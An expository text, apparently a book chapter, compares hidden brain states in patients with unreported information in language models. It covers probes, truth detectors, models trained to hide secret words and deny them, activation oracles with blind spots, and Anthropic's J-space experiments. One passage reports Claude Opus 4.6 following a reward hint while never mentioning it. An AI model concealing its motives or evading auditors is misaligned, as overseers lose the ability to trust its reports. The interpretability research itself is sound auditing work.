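People with *anosognosia* are unaware of a disability and may keep denying it despite obvious evidence. Typically, a stroke in the right hemisphere has paralysed the left arm, and the patient insists that the arm works. In a 2008 experiment by Aikaterini Fotopoulou and colleagues, such claims partly reflected an internal state. The researchers placed a realistic rubber hand where four patients with anosognosia would take it for their own left hand. When the hand stayed still, the patients were more likely to claim it had moved if they had just tried to move it than if they expected an experimenter to move it. Four paralysed patients without anosognosia did not make this mistake.

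Four patients are too few to explain the condition, but the result shows how a report can be based on the wrong information. The patients did intend to move, and they seem to have treated that intention as evidence about the arm.

### Following commands without moving

A patient who cannot speak or move cannot give a report. Doctors diagnose a *vegetative state* when someone is awake at times but shows no sign of awareness. In 2006 Adrian Owen and colleagues tested a 23-year-old woman who had met the criteria since a traffic accident five months earlier. They used functional MRI, which detects changes in blood oxygen that accompany brain activity. During the scan, they told her at some points to imagine playing tennis and at others to imagine walking through the rooms of her home. Imagining tennis activated an area involved in planning movements, and imagining the walk activated areas involved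 in navigation. Her responses looked the same as those of healthy volunteers.

Critics suggested that the word "tennis" might have triggered the activity automatically. Brains do respond to speech without a command. *Can she hear me?* mentions a 2005 study in which minimally conscious patients, who show slight or intermittent signs of awareness, had nearly normal brain activity when merely listening to language. Owen and colleagues answered that the woman's activity lasted the full 30 seconds, until they told her to rest, and that a healthy person who heard the same words without an instruction did not show it.

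Brain activity in response to a sentence shows that the brain represents something about it. To keep imagining tennis for half a minute, a patient has to understand the instruction, remember it and act on it, which comes close to the rational control of action in Block's definition of access. *Uncovering Consciousness in Unresponsive ICU Patients* therefore separates patients who follow commands in a scanner from those whose brains only process language.

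In 2010 Martin Monti, Owen and colleagues used the method to communicate with a patient. Five of 54 patients could produce the two kinds of activity on command. One of the five then imagined tennis to mean "yes" and his home to mean "no", or the reverse, and correctly answered five of six questions about his life. On the sixth, the researchers found no clear activity of either kind. The brain recordings revealed his access to this information and also gave him a way to report it.

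The largest study so far is *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024), which collected results from 353 adults at six centres in several countries. Some patients had functional MRI, some had EEG, which records electrical activity through the scalp, and about a third had both. Of the 241 patients who did not respond to commands at the bedside, 60 (25%) followed a command in at least one of the brain tests.

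Just over half of those 60 patients already showed other signs of awareness, such as following an object with their eyes. The published percentages imply that about 140 of the 241 showed no such signs, and that about 28 of these (20%) passed. The share of unresponsive patients who passed also ranged from 2% to 45% between centres, which used different tasks and recruited different patients. The 25% figure is therefore not a reliable estimate for unresponsive patients in general.

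Bodien and colleagues gave the same kind of test to 112 patients who could visibly follow commands or speak intelligibly. Only 43, or 38%, passed, so the test missed the ability in the other 69. Even healthy volunteers did not always pass in the earlier studies that validated the methods, where pass rates ranged from 70% to 100%. The tests may demand more concentration and memory than squeezing a doctor's hand, patients' alertness fluctuates, and the researchers set strict thresholds to avoid false positives.

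If the test misses 62% of unresponsive patients who could follow a command, a failure says little. Suppose a doctor thinks it equally likely that a patient can or cannot understand and follow instructions, and that the test never gives a false positive. After a failed test, the probability that the patient can is

0.5 × 0.62 / (0.5 × 0.62 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.38.

On the same assumptions, the true share of the 241 unresponsive patients who can follow commands would be about 0.25 / 0.38, or roughly two-thirds. This figure illustrates how much the result depends on the miss rate, but it is not a reliable estimate. Unresponsive patients who can follow commands may be better or worse at these tasks than patients who visibly respond, and even a small rate of false positives would lower the figure.

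The two brain tests, functional MRI and EEG, also hardly agreed. Their agreement was between 0.02 and 0.04 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Bodien and colleagues suggest that patients' awareness may have fluctuated between tests or that the methods measure different things. Some of the passes may also have been errors, although the strict thresholds make that less likely for any one patient. Repeated passes, or answers to questions like those Monti's patient gave, are much stronger evidence than a single pass.

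### Decoding images that people say they do not have

Researchers have recently used brain recordings to question the reports of people who can speak normally. About 4% of people have weak or absent mental imagery, called *aphantasia*. When asked to picture a beach, they can describe one but report no mental image of it.

In *Imageless imagery in aphantasia revealed by early visual cortex decoding*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) scanned people while they looked at coloured striped patterns or tried to imagine them. Matson (2025), in *Mind blindness decoded*, reports that 14 participants had aphantasia and 18 had typical imagery. The researchers trained a classifier on activity in the primary visual cortex, much as others train probes on a language model's activations. It identified the pattern people were trying to imagine equally well in both groups.

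In a second test, a classifier trained to recognise the patterns people were seeing could also recognise the patterns they were imagining if they had typical imagery, but not if they had aphantasia. In people with aphantasia, imagery-related activity was also on the same side of the brain as the imagined pattern, instead of the usual opposite side. Chang and colleagues conclude that people with aphantasia have a representation related to imagery that contains less sensory information, or contains it in a changed form.

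In *Aphantasia as imagery blindsight*, Michel, Morales and colleagues argue that most people with aphantasia have mental images without being aware of them. Some do as well as other people on mental rotation tasks and, like them, take longer when the angle is larger. They volunteer fewer details when they describe a memory but do well on forced-choice memory tests, as one would expect if they hold information they are reluctant to volunteer.

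The classifier's failure to transfer from seeing to imagining is a problem for this view. Blomkvist (2025), in *Unconscious imagery in aphantasia?*, argues that an unconscious image of a striped pattern should have the same content and picture-like format as the sight of it. If the classifier fails because the content differs, it is hard to see how the image could help anyone solve a visual task, and if it fails because the format differs, there is little reason to call it an image. *Absence of shared representation in the visual cortex challenges unconscious imagery* also denies that activity unlike perception should count as imagery. Phillips, in *Aphantasia reimagined*, suggests instead that these people lack images of how objects look but keep spatial imagery, so their reports and their good performance both accurately reflect the imagery they have.

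The neuroscientist Giulia Cabbai and colleagues played sounds such as barking to people with and without aphantasia. Scientific American's *Many people don’t see mental images. The reason offers clues to consciousness* reports that the researchers could decode the source of the sound from the visual cortex in both groups. But when they asked people to visualise the source deliberately, decoding failed in those with aphantasia, although Chang and colleagues had managed to decode such deliberate attempts.

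A classifier needs only a consistent difference in brain activity between two conditions, so it could succeed because a person attends to the idea of red vertical stripes without forming anything like a picture. The people in Chang's study also knew which pattern they were trying to imagine and could have named it, so the decoded information was not hidden from them the way the patch's position was hidden from D.B. The dispute is about whether they also had an image, which the classifier's success cannot settle.

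Bartolomeo and Arcangeli (2026) describe a similar difference in *Congenital aphantasia is not imagery blindsight*. Blindsight patients often feel that they are guessing, whereas people with aphantasia say they just know, for example, that spinach is darker than lettuce.

A more informative test would decode details that a person could not easily put into words and check whether she uses them. *Working memory signals in early visual cortex* comes closer to this. It asked people with strong and weak imagery to remember images briefly, and reconstructed the images from activity in the visual cortex equally well in both groups. The better the reconstruction, the more precisely people remembered, even among those with no imagery. This correlation would be expected if they were using the information, but it could also arise if a memory stored elsewhere in the brain guided their answers and left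 a copy in the visual cortex. Telling these apart would require disturbing activity in the visual cortex to see whether the answers got worse.

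## Reading unreported information from a language model's internal states

A classifier that can identify from brain activity what someone is trying to imagine doesn't show that the person uses the decoded information. The same problem arises with language models, but researchers can investigate it more directly because they can record every activation, repeat a run with a single change, and train a model to withhold information they already know.

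### Training and testing a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model's activations distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. She can train a probe on pairs such as "What is the capital of France? Paris" and "What is the capital of France? Lyon", labelled as correct or incorrect. Like the probe for Spanish and French, it combines the activations *h* with fitted weights *w* and a constant *b*. She then converts the result into a probability that the answer is correct:

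*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*w·h + b*)).

For example, suppose each activation has only two numbers and training gives *w* = (2, −1) and *b* = −1. A new pair with *h* = (1.5, 0.5) gives 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, so *p* = 0.82. Another pair with *h* = (0.5, 1) gives 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, so *p* = 0.27. The probe classifies the first answer as correct and the second as incorrect.

Real activations have thousands of numbers, so a probe can easily fit its training examples. With 1,000 examples of 4,000 numbers each, some choice of weights will almost always reproduce any set of labels, even labels assigned by coin toss. The researcher therefore has to test the probe on new examples, preferably about other topics. If the correct answers in her data are all capitals and the incorrect ones are smaller towns, the probe may have learned to detect large cities, in which case it will fail on questions about authors.

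Control labels show how much the probe can learn by itself. The researcher gives each city a random label, trains the same kind of probe to predict it, and tests the probe on new sentences about the same cities. This probe can succeed only by memorising each city's label. If the original probe scores 90% on the real labels, that is poor evidence that the model represents correctness when the control probe scores 88% on the random ones, and much better evidence when it scores 55%.

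A probe can also pass an ordinary test by detecting something that correlates with the label. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained 20 copies of a model to each hide one of five secret words. A probe identified a copy's word almost perfectly, even when the copy was answering an unrelated request. But activations from the same copies appeared in both the training and the test data, so the probe may have identified the copy instead of the word. Testing it only on copies left out of its training data would have distinguished between these explanations.

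None of these controls shows that the model uses the information. To show that, researchers have to change the activations along the direction the probe found and see whether the model's behaviour changes more than it does after a random change of the same size. If it does not, the result is hard to interpret, because the model may hold the same information at positions or layers that the change did not reach.

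### Truth probes

Early work raised hopes of a general lie detector. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced contrast-consistent search, which looks for a truth direction without using any labels. It answers each question with both "yes" and "no" and trains a probe to give the two versions probabilities *p*₊ and *p*₋ that minimise

(*p*₊ − (1 − *p*₋))² + min(*p*₊, *p*₋)².

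The first term is small if the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second penalises probabilities near 0.5. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

Properties other than truth also satisfy this condition. If a passage mentions a character's opinion, "the answer this character would give" also flips between "yes" and "no". *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that the method finds whichever suitable feature is most prominent, which may not be the model's knowledge.

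In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell instead trained a small neural network on statements labelled true or false. Later researchers have mostly tested how well probes trained on such labels work on new material. They usually report the probability that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one. This probability is 1 for a perfect probe, 0.5 for guessing, and 0 for a probe that scores every false statement above every true one.

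Some probes get negated statements backwards. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple factual statements and tested them on negated versions. Probes on layers 4 to 10 were nearly perfect on the original kind but scored about 0 on the negated ones. They may have learned whether the words in a statement belong together, as "Paris" and "France" do with or without a "not". Probes on the middle layers did not have this problem. More capable models also seem to represent negation better, since *Probing the Geometry of Truth* found that probes worked on negated statements for all six topics in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct but for none in the much weaker Llama-2-7B.

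Applying a probe to a task it was not trained on is a harder test. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes trained on one task widely failed on others, and concluded that models represent truthfulness along unrelated directions in different tasks. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) reworded statements without changing their meaning and concluded that truthfulness representations rely on superficial resemblance.

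*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports better results. Its probes scored above 0.95 on the kind of material they were trained on. Probes trained on sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear, failed to distinguish ordinary truths from falsehoods, but a probe trained on all the kinds of material did well on all of them. So some direction works across all these kinds of lie, but researchers need examples of each kind to find it, and they may have no examples of the lies they most want to detect.

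### Facts that models rank correctly but do not produce

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a model holds particular facts that it fails to state. It defines knowledge as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. For each question, it pairs every correct answer with every plausible incorrect one and calculates the share of pairs in which a given score ranks the correct answer higher. An *external* score uses only the probabilities the model assigns to tokens, while an *internal* score can use the model's activations. A model has *hidden knowledge* if some internal score ranks answers better than any external score does.

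One of their questions asked Gemma 2 9B which company makes the Volvo B58. This is a bus, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Two of the six candidate answers were correct ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four were not, which gives 2 × 4 = 8 pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer.

| Score | Highest-ranked answer | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of producing the answer | BMW | 3 of 8 |
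| Probability of saying "True" when asked if the answer is correct | BMW Group and Volvo Buses (tied) | 5 of 8 |
| Probe | Volvo Buses | 8 of 8 |

The probe gave "Volvo Buses" a probability of only 0.465. With a cut-off of 0.5, the probe would have classified every candidate as wrong, even though it ranked them all correctly. As with the cautious observer of faint lights, a comparison can reveal information that a yes-or-no judgement misses.

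Gekhman and colleagues did the same for about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They tested three small open models, using a probe trained on separate questions. The probe ranked answers better than every external score they tried, for every model and type of question. Its average relative advantage over the best of these scores was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

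The researchers also had each model answer each question 1,000 times. In 56% of cases all 1,000 answers were wrong, so the researchers added the right answer to the list. For 9% of all questions, the probe then ranked this answer above every wrong one, although the model had never produced it. The figure was 7.2% when they counted only questions where the model also gave the right answer a probability below 1%.

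This result is more surprising the more wrong answers the probe had to rank below the correct one. With 50 wrong answers, a random ranking would put the correct one first about 2% of the time. The probe might also have learned to favour answers the model is likely to give, because the correct answers in the probe's training data were the model's most likely ones. But that bias would have lowered the score of an answer that never came up in 1,000 attempts.

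### A failure of access or only of generation

At least part of this gap is specific to generation. When a model was asked whether each candidate answer was correct, its responses always ranked the candidates better than its probability of generating them did. So the models could use information to judge answers they would rarely have given, and this use of information is a form of access.

People in a tip-of-the-tongue state often recover a word when they hear its first sound. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 open models a similar cue, the first token of the right answer, and let them continue. On English questions whose answers had at least two tokens, the cue corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors. The token gives away part of the answer, so a correction does not prove that the model already had the fact. But the models continued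 more confidently from a correct first token than from an incorrect one of the same type to which they had assigned equal probability. They could also answer most of the corrected questions correctly by reasoning first.

Larger models show a similar pattern. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) counted a fact as encoded if a model could usually supply it when given the Wikipedia passage leading up to it, and as known if the model could answer four questions about it, two of which asked for it in reverse. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of 2,150 facts, but without intermediate reasoning they failed to recall 25–33%. Across the models tested, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had encoded but did not know directly. Calderon and colleagues suggest that the right prompt may often bring out facts that seem readable only from a model's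 activations.

Most of the evidence therefore points to a difficulty in producing answers, which a cue, a list of options or more reasoning can often overcome. The gap that remains after a model has judged each answer could be a real lack of access, or it could mean that asking for a one-word judgement is a poor way to find out what the model knows.

### Secrets planted by researchers

Researchers who study ordinary facts have to infer what a model knows. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, avoided this by training models to use a secret while denying that they had it. They planted three kinds:

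- *Taboo* models give hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never say it.
- *Side-constraint* models follow an encoded instruction in the prompt, such as to reply in Polish, without revealing what it says.
- *User-gender* models give advice suited to either a man or a woman, but deny knowing the user's gender.

The researchers confirmed that the models used their secret knowledge. When asked to hint at any word, for example, the Taboo models consistently chose the secret one. A smaller language model, acting as an auditor, then guessed the secret from a conversation and the results of one reading method.

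Some of the methods used activations. The *logit lens* multiplies the activations at a middle layer by the matrix that normally produces the final scores, which shows which tokens score highest at that point. A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that breaks an activation into a few recurring patterns, which researchers can label. Both methods helped the auditor when the conversation was ordinary. The same readings from a model without the secret generally did not help, so the useful signal came from the training.

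These methods helped less when the prompts asked for the secret directly. The best methods had the model continue a partly written text instead of answering as an assistant, and didn't use its activations. With them, the auditor succeeded more than 90% of the time on the side-constraint and user-gender models. Almost no method worked on the Taboo models. Cywiński and colleagues point out that a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, so its activations may not represent the secret at that moment.

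In an earlier draft of the study, the activation-based methods were far more effective on the Taboo models. The researchers had trained those models on little besides their secret, which biased their activations towards it in general. When the researchers added ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training, the advantage shrank. Success on a planted secret may therefore overstate how well a method would find information that a model learned in ordinary training.

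### Models that put activations into words

An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made each oracle from a copy of the model it was to read. To use one, they record an activation *v* from the target model and write a question that includes a placeholder token. At an early layer of the oracle, they replace the placeholder's activation *h* with

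*h* + ‖*h*‖ · *v*/‖*v*‖,

where ‖*h*‖ is the length of *h*, so the added vector is as long as the original one. The oracle then answers in ordinary language.

The oracles trained on about a million examples of three tasks: answering questions about a model's hidden instructions, classifying text, and predicting the words just before or after an activation. None of the training activations came from a model with a planted secret, but an oracle still named the Taboo word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used activations. On the side-constraint models it scored 59%, compared with 52%. The oracles often guessed wrong, however, and they would answer even with little evidence because they weren't trained to express uncertainty.

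A correct answer may also reveal only what a careful reader could learn from the conversation. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes *text inversion*, in which an oracle reconstructs the surrounding text from an activation and answers from that text. To test for this, Karvonen and colleagues trained models on facts about 100 invented people and gave them only a person's name. Oracles for the open models answered open-ended questions correctly about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for copies without this training. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. The oracles must have got some of these facts from the activations, since the text did not contain them.

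*Natural language autoencoders* learn to put a model's activations into words without needing questions or correct answers to train on. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two models together. A *verbalizer* turns an activation into a short text, and a *reconstructor* is trained to recover the activation from that text alone. The verbalizer gets a higher reward when the reconstruction is closer to the original activation. The trained pairs recovered 60–80% of the variation between activations.

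*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gave the same text to three models with different Taboo words and obtained three different answers, so the explanations are not simply copies of the input recovered by text inversion.

But the explanations often contain false claims. Given a passage about Korean historical records, a verbalizer named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims were more reliable when they concerned general themes rather than specific details, or when they recurred at several positions in the text. They could check these claims against the text, which isn't possible for claims about what the model was thinking.

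Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the training goal allows a description to contain enough information to identify an activation and still be wrong about it. Suppose a verbalizer always wrote "king" for passages about queens and "queen" for passages about kings. The reconstructor could learn the swap and recover every activation perfectly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing the explanations or translating them into French made reconstruction only slightly worse. The verbalizer and reconstructor therefore probably do not rely on a code hidden in the exact wording, but a consistent error like the king/queen swap would survive translation.

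They also found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) studied other models and curbed the growth of confabulation by changing what the reconstructor predicts. Their reconstructor models the whole range of activations that would fit an explanation, instead of a single activation.

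Researchers can better check individual explanations by intervening on the model's activations. In one test, they asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, with a system prompt showing that even numbers would earn a reward. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the explanations of its activations did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in these explanations, used the reconstructor to turn the edit into a vector, and added that vector to the model's activations. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did with a random vector added. This supports the explanations, although the model's original behaviour was fragile and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

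### Blind spots in the readers

One might expect an oracle to read a model better after training on that model's activations. In July 2026, Bersia and Gaintseva reported the opposite. They trained oracles on models that were hiding the word "leaf", "moon", "wave", "flag" or "book", then asked each oracle to name the word that a model was hiding. The clearest results came from models that gave hints and whose own training had consisted entirely of the Taboo game:

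| Oracle's training | Named the exact word |
|---|---|
| Activations from the original model, with no secret | 94% |
| Activations from a model hiding a different word | 71% |
| Activations from a model hiding the same word | 35% |

The failure was specific to the word from the model the oracle was trained on. When a model was hiding both "leaf" and "moon", an oracle trained on a "leaf" model gave "moon" a much higher probability than "leaf", and an oracle trained on a "moon" model did the reverse. The differences were smaller for models that had learned to refuse instead of hinting, which were harder for every oracle to read.

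Probes could still find the missing word inside the oracle. When Bersia and Gaintseva removed the changes that training had made to the oracle's middle layers, its probability of naming the word rose again. The training had apparently affected how the oracle turned information into an answer. The oracle probably learned to ignore the word because it was present in the background of all the training activations but never helped answer the training questions.

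The oracles with blind spots often confidently gave a different word, which resembles human confabulation. An auditor who trusted the oracle's answer would wrongly conclude that the target model was not hiding the word. The study covers only one type of model and five words, but it shows that developers need to test a reader on secrets they already know, including any that were present throughout the reader's training.

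### Withheld information and unusable information

When someone finds information in a model's internal states that the model has not reported, the model may be withholding it or may be unable to use it. The planted secrets are fairly clear cases of withholding, at least in the sense that the models were trained not to disclose information they could use. A Taboo model's hints depend on its secret word, and a user-gender model usually reveals the user's gender when it is no longer answering as an assistant.

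The traces that probes found while Taboo models answered unrelated requests may identify the hidden word, but nothing shows that the models were using it at the time. A model may also act on information that it cannot put into words. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that a model with a *backdoor*, a hidden trigger that changes its behaviour, may be unable to say what the trigger is.

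The oracles with blind spots are harder to classify. Like a Taboo model, they represent a word but do not output it, though nobody trained them to withhold it. They may still be able to use the word to some extent, since the oracles that named the exact word 35% of the time gave either the word or something close in meaning 51% of the time. Asking them to choose the word from a list would show whether they can recognise a word that they fail to produce.

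## Which internal representations a language model can put into words

A probe detects whatever a researcher has trained it to detect. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Wes Gurnee, Nicholas Sofroniew, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic instead looked for activation patterns that dispose a model to say particular words, then tested what else the model uses those patterns for. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

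### The Jacobian lens

The logit lens assumes that every layer stores information in the same format as the last one, which is roughly true of late layers but not earlier ones. The *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, corrects for what the remaining layers would do.

Let *h(t)* be the activation at some layer and position *t*, and let *f(t′)* be the vector that the last layer produces at position *t′*. A small change to one number in *h(t)* may shift every number in *f(t′)*. The *Jacobian*, ∂*f(t′)*/∂*h(t)*, is the table of these shifts, with one entry for each pair of numbers. For each layer, Gurnee and colleagues calculated an average table,

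*J* = E[∂*f(t′)*/∂*h(t)*],

where E is the average over 1,000 passages of text, all positions *t*, and all positions *t′* from *t* onwards. To read an activation *h*, they multiply it by *J* and apply the model's usual final step:

lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* · norm(*Jh*)).

Here norm rescales the vector, *W* is the matrix that gives every token a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The highest-ranked words are those that the activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later, on average across many contexts.

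Averaging over contexts separates the words a model could produce from the words it is about to produce. Suppose a researcher slightly strengthens a model's pattern for "spider" in ten different contexts. In eight of them, this raises the score of "spider" somewhere later in the text by 0.5. In one context, a question about legs, it raises the score of "eight" by 2. A Jacobian from that context alone would link the pattern mainly to "eight". Averaged over all ten contexts, the effect is 0.4 for "spider" and 0.2 for "eight", so the lens links the pattern to "spider".

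*J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article on Hugging Face, compares the two lenses on Gemma 3 4B, an open model with 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26. The J-lens showed "spiders" at layer 21 and ranked it first in layers 22 to 24, before words such as "legs" replaced it.

The J-lens produces mostly noise in roughly the first third of Claude's layers and mainly shows the next token in the last few. In the layers in between, it often shows words that are neither in the text nor about to appear in the output.

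### How the J-space is defined

Each token in the vocabulary has a *J-lens vector*, the direction in which a small change to the activations raises that token's average score the most. There are more tokens than numbers in an activation, so some combination of these vectors can reproduce any activation. To pick out a distinctive part of the model's activity, the researchers allow only a few vectors at once, usually no more than 25, and only with positive weights. The *J-space* is the set of activations that these restricted combinations can produce. Any activation splits into a *J-space component*, which is the nearest point in the J-space, and a remainder.

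For example, suppose an activation has only two numbers, the J-lens vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), and a combination may use only one vector. The closest allowed combination to the activation (3, 1) is three times the first vector, so the activation's J-space component is (3, 0) and its remainder is (0, 1).

The limit is 25 because, in the middle layers, adding another J-lens vector after about 25 typically improves the reconstruction of an activation less than adding a random direction does. Even with that many vectors, the J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variation in activations beyond what random directions would explain, so most of what the model represents is outside it.

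### Changing what the model reports

In the simplest test of report, the researchers asked Claude to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Just before Claude answered "Soccer", that word ranked high in the J-lens. Anthropic raises the possible objection that the representation might track the answer without affecting it, as a scoreboard tracks a game. To rule this out, the researchers edited the activations.

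They first measure how much of each of two J-lens vectors an activation contains, then exchange the two amounts. If the activation contains 5 units of "Soccer" and 1 of "Rugby", the edited activation is

*h′* = *h* − 4*v*(Soccer) + 4*v*(Rugby),

and everything else stays the same. After this swap, Claude said it had thought of rugby.

This shows that the J-lens vectors influence the report, but other directions that represent rugby might influence it just as much. Gurnee and colleagues therefore made a vector for each concept without using the lens. They recorded Claude's activations on the prompt "Tell me about" followed by the concept, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. The J-space component of these vectors typically accounted for only 6–7% of their variance.

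They then repeated the swaps with each part separately, using only new items that had not been among Claude's ten most likely answers. Swapping the J-space components moved the new item into the top five in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainders and 88% for the J-lens vectors themselves. These figures count large shifts towards the new item, including cases where Claude's stated answer might not have changed.

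The researchers also scaled both parts to the same length. A part with 6–7% of the variance is normally about a quarter as long as the remainder, so scaling made it nearly four times stronger relative to the remainder than usual. The comparison therefore measures how effective each part is at equal length rather than how much it ordinarily contributes.

Another control, which avoids this problem, tests whether the remainder affects the answer because later layers use it to write the concept back into the J-space. When the researchers held the relevant J-space values at their original levels throughout the run, the remainder's effect fell from 5% to zero.

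The researchers also tested whether Claude could name a thought injected into its activations. They told Claude that they might have planted a thought, and added a J-lens vector, such as the one for "lightning", to its activations throughout the user's message. They wrote the start of Claude's answer, which said that it had detected a thought, and let Claude continue by naming the thought. Claude named the planted concept in most trials. Injecting only the J-space component of a concept vector worked nearly as well, but injecting only the remainder rarely worked, even at several times the strength.

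The planted vector did not make Claude say "lightning" earlier in its reply, so it was not making Claude more likely to say the word in general. But because the researchers had supplied the claim of detection, the test shows only that Claude could identify a planted concept, not that it had noticed one.

The information probably reaches the answer through a small number of *attention heads*, the parts of a model that carry information between positions in the text. When the researchers switched off the 1% of middle-layer heads that were best at copying J-space content, Claude named the planted concept 9% of the time, down from 54%. Switching off random heads did not lower the rate.

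### Bringing information into the J-space

Claude can, to some extent, hold a concept in mind when asked, as people can. When it was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" topped the J-lens ranking in several layers. But this control is weak. Mentioning a concept in the prompt put it in the J-space almost as often as an instruction to focus on it. Telling Claude not to think about the concept did little to keep it out, and describing it as irrelevant to the task worked better.

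When the model was told not to think about something, its J-space also often contained words for failure (93% of trials) and "damn" (82%). Before Anthropic trained the model to act as an assistant, the figures were 17% and 30%. Dehaene and Naccache treat these words as similar to human error monitoring. The words could also be a reaction to the instruction itself, since the researchers did not show that failing to follow it caused them.

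Instructions can change the J-space without necessarily changing the model's other representations. In one experiment, researchers told Claude to imagine that a piece of JavaScript code was written in Python. The word "python" rose sharply in the J-lens ranking, but a probe for Python, with its J-space component removed, hardly responded. The same probe responded strongly to real Python code. Conversely, a sentence in the past tense strongly activated a probe for tense, while "past" stayed far down the J-lens ranking.

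### Information that guides the output by another route

The experiment in which researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" covered eight passages. The swap almost always changed Claude's answer when it had to name the language or answer a question that depended on it, such as how to say "hello". The swap did not change the language in which Claude continued the passage. In a fourth task, Claude had to say whether the passage switched languages partway through, and it still noticed an inserted French sentence after the swap. The name of the language appeared in the J-lens about equally often in all four tasks.

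So a model can do a task without relying on a word that is in its J-space. The experiment is limited, though, because the researchers edited only the positions of the question. When Claude continued the passage, it could still draw on unedited activations from the Spanish text, including any J-space content there.

The line-length experiment does not have this limitation, because the researchers edited every position. They gave Claude 11 passages with lines of roughly equal length and set three tasks:

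| Task | Numbers in the J-lens | Answer before the swap | Answer after swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the passage | Almost none | Breaks the line in about the right place | No change |
| State the line length | Some | "46" | "65" |
| Give the first letter of the line length | Most | "F" | "S" |

The same information apparently enters the J-space when a question requires it. In the first-letter task, Claude never outputs a number, yet numbers appeared more often than when it had to state one, so the J-lens was not simply predicting the answer.

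The unchanged line breaks are weaker evidence. If the J-space contains no count, swapping one count for another there would change little, so the line breaks were almost guaranteed to stay the same. Claude must still have tracked the line length in some form to break the lines correctly. That form may lie outside the representations the model draws on for its reports, or the J-lens may be unable to read it.

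### Steps that the model never says

To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the animal and then recall how many legs it has. "Spider" appeared in Claude's middle layers, though not in the prompt or the answer. When the researchers replaced it with "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6.

They tried 50 such *two-hop* questions, choosing each replacement at random from the same category. The answer changed to match the replacement in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5.

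Swapping the vector for "spider" with the one for "ant" typically took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping "8" for "6". If the "spider" vector contained some of the answer "8", the animal swap would not show a separate step, but then both swaps should work at the same depth.

The researchers again compared the J-space component with the remainder, this time on 90 questions, with probes for the unspoken step. The J-space component accounted for about 10–15% of each probe's variance.

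| What the researchers swapped | New item reached the top five reports | Two-hop answer changed to match |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space components | 59% | 61% |
| Remainders | 5% | 28% |
| Remainders, with J-space values held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The remainders affected reasoning much more than report. Most of the effect on reasoning disappeared when the researchers held the J-space fixed, which suggests that later layers had been using the remainders to rewrite the J-space.

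A workspace should also make the same information available to different processes. Replacing "France" with "China" changed Claude's answers about the country's capital, language and continent to Beijing, Chinese and Asia. But only 76 of 192 swaps of countries, months, animals and numbers produced the right new answer, or 101 at double strength. At normal strength, 42 of the 48 country swaps succeeded, and none of the 48 number swaps. Swaps tended to fail when the original concept was only weakly present in the J-space. *J-Space* treats these results as meaningful evidence that the model reuses the concept, but not as evidence that the concept fully controls the answer.

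### What a model loses without its J-space

To suppress the J-space as a whole, the researchers removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at each position across a range of layers. They kept vectors for the model's ten most likely output words to avoid directly blocking its answer. Accuracy on two-hop questions fell to nearly zero in the strongest version. The model remained almost as good at answering multiple-choice questions, judging whether a review was positive, and finding answers in a passage. Its summaries, translations and sonnets became worse than those of an intact Haiku 4.5.

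The model's performance on school maths problems was much less affected when it wrote out its working than when it answered directly. Writing the steps down probably reduces the need to hold them internally.

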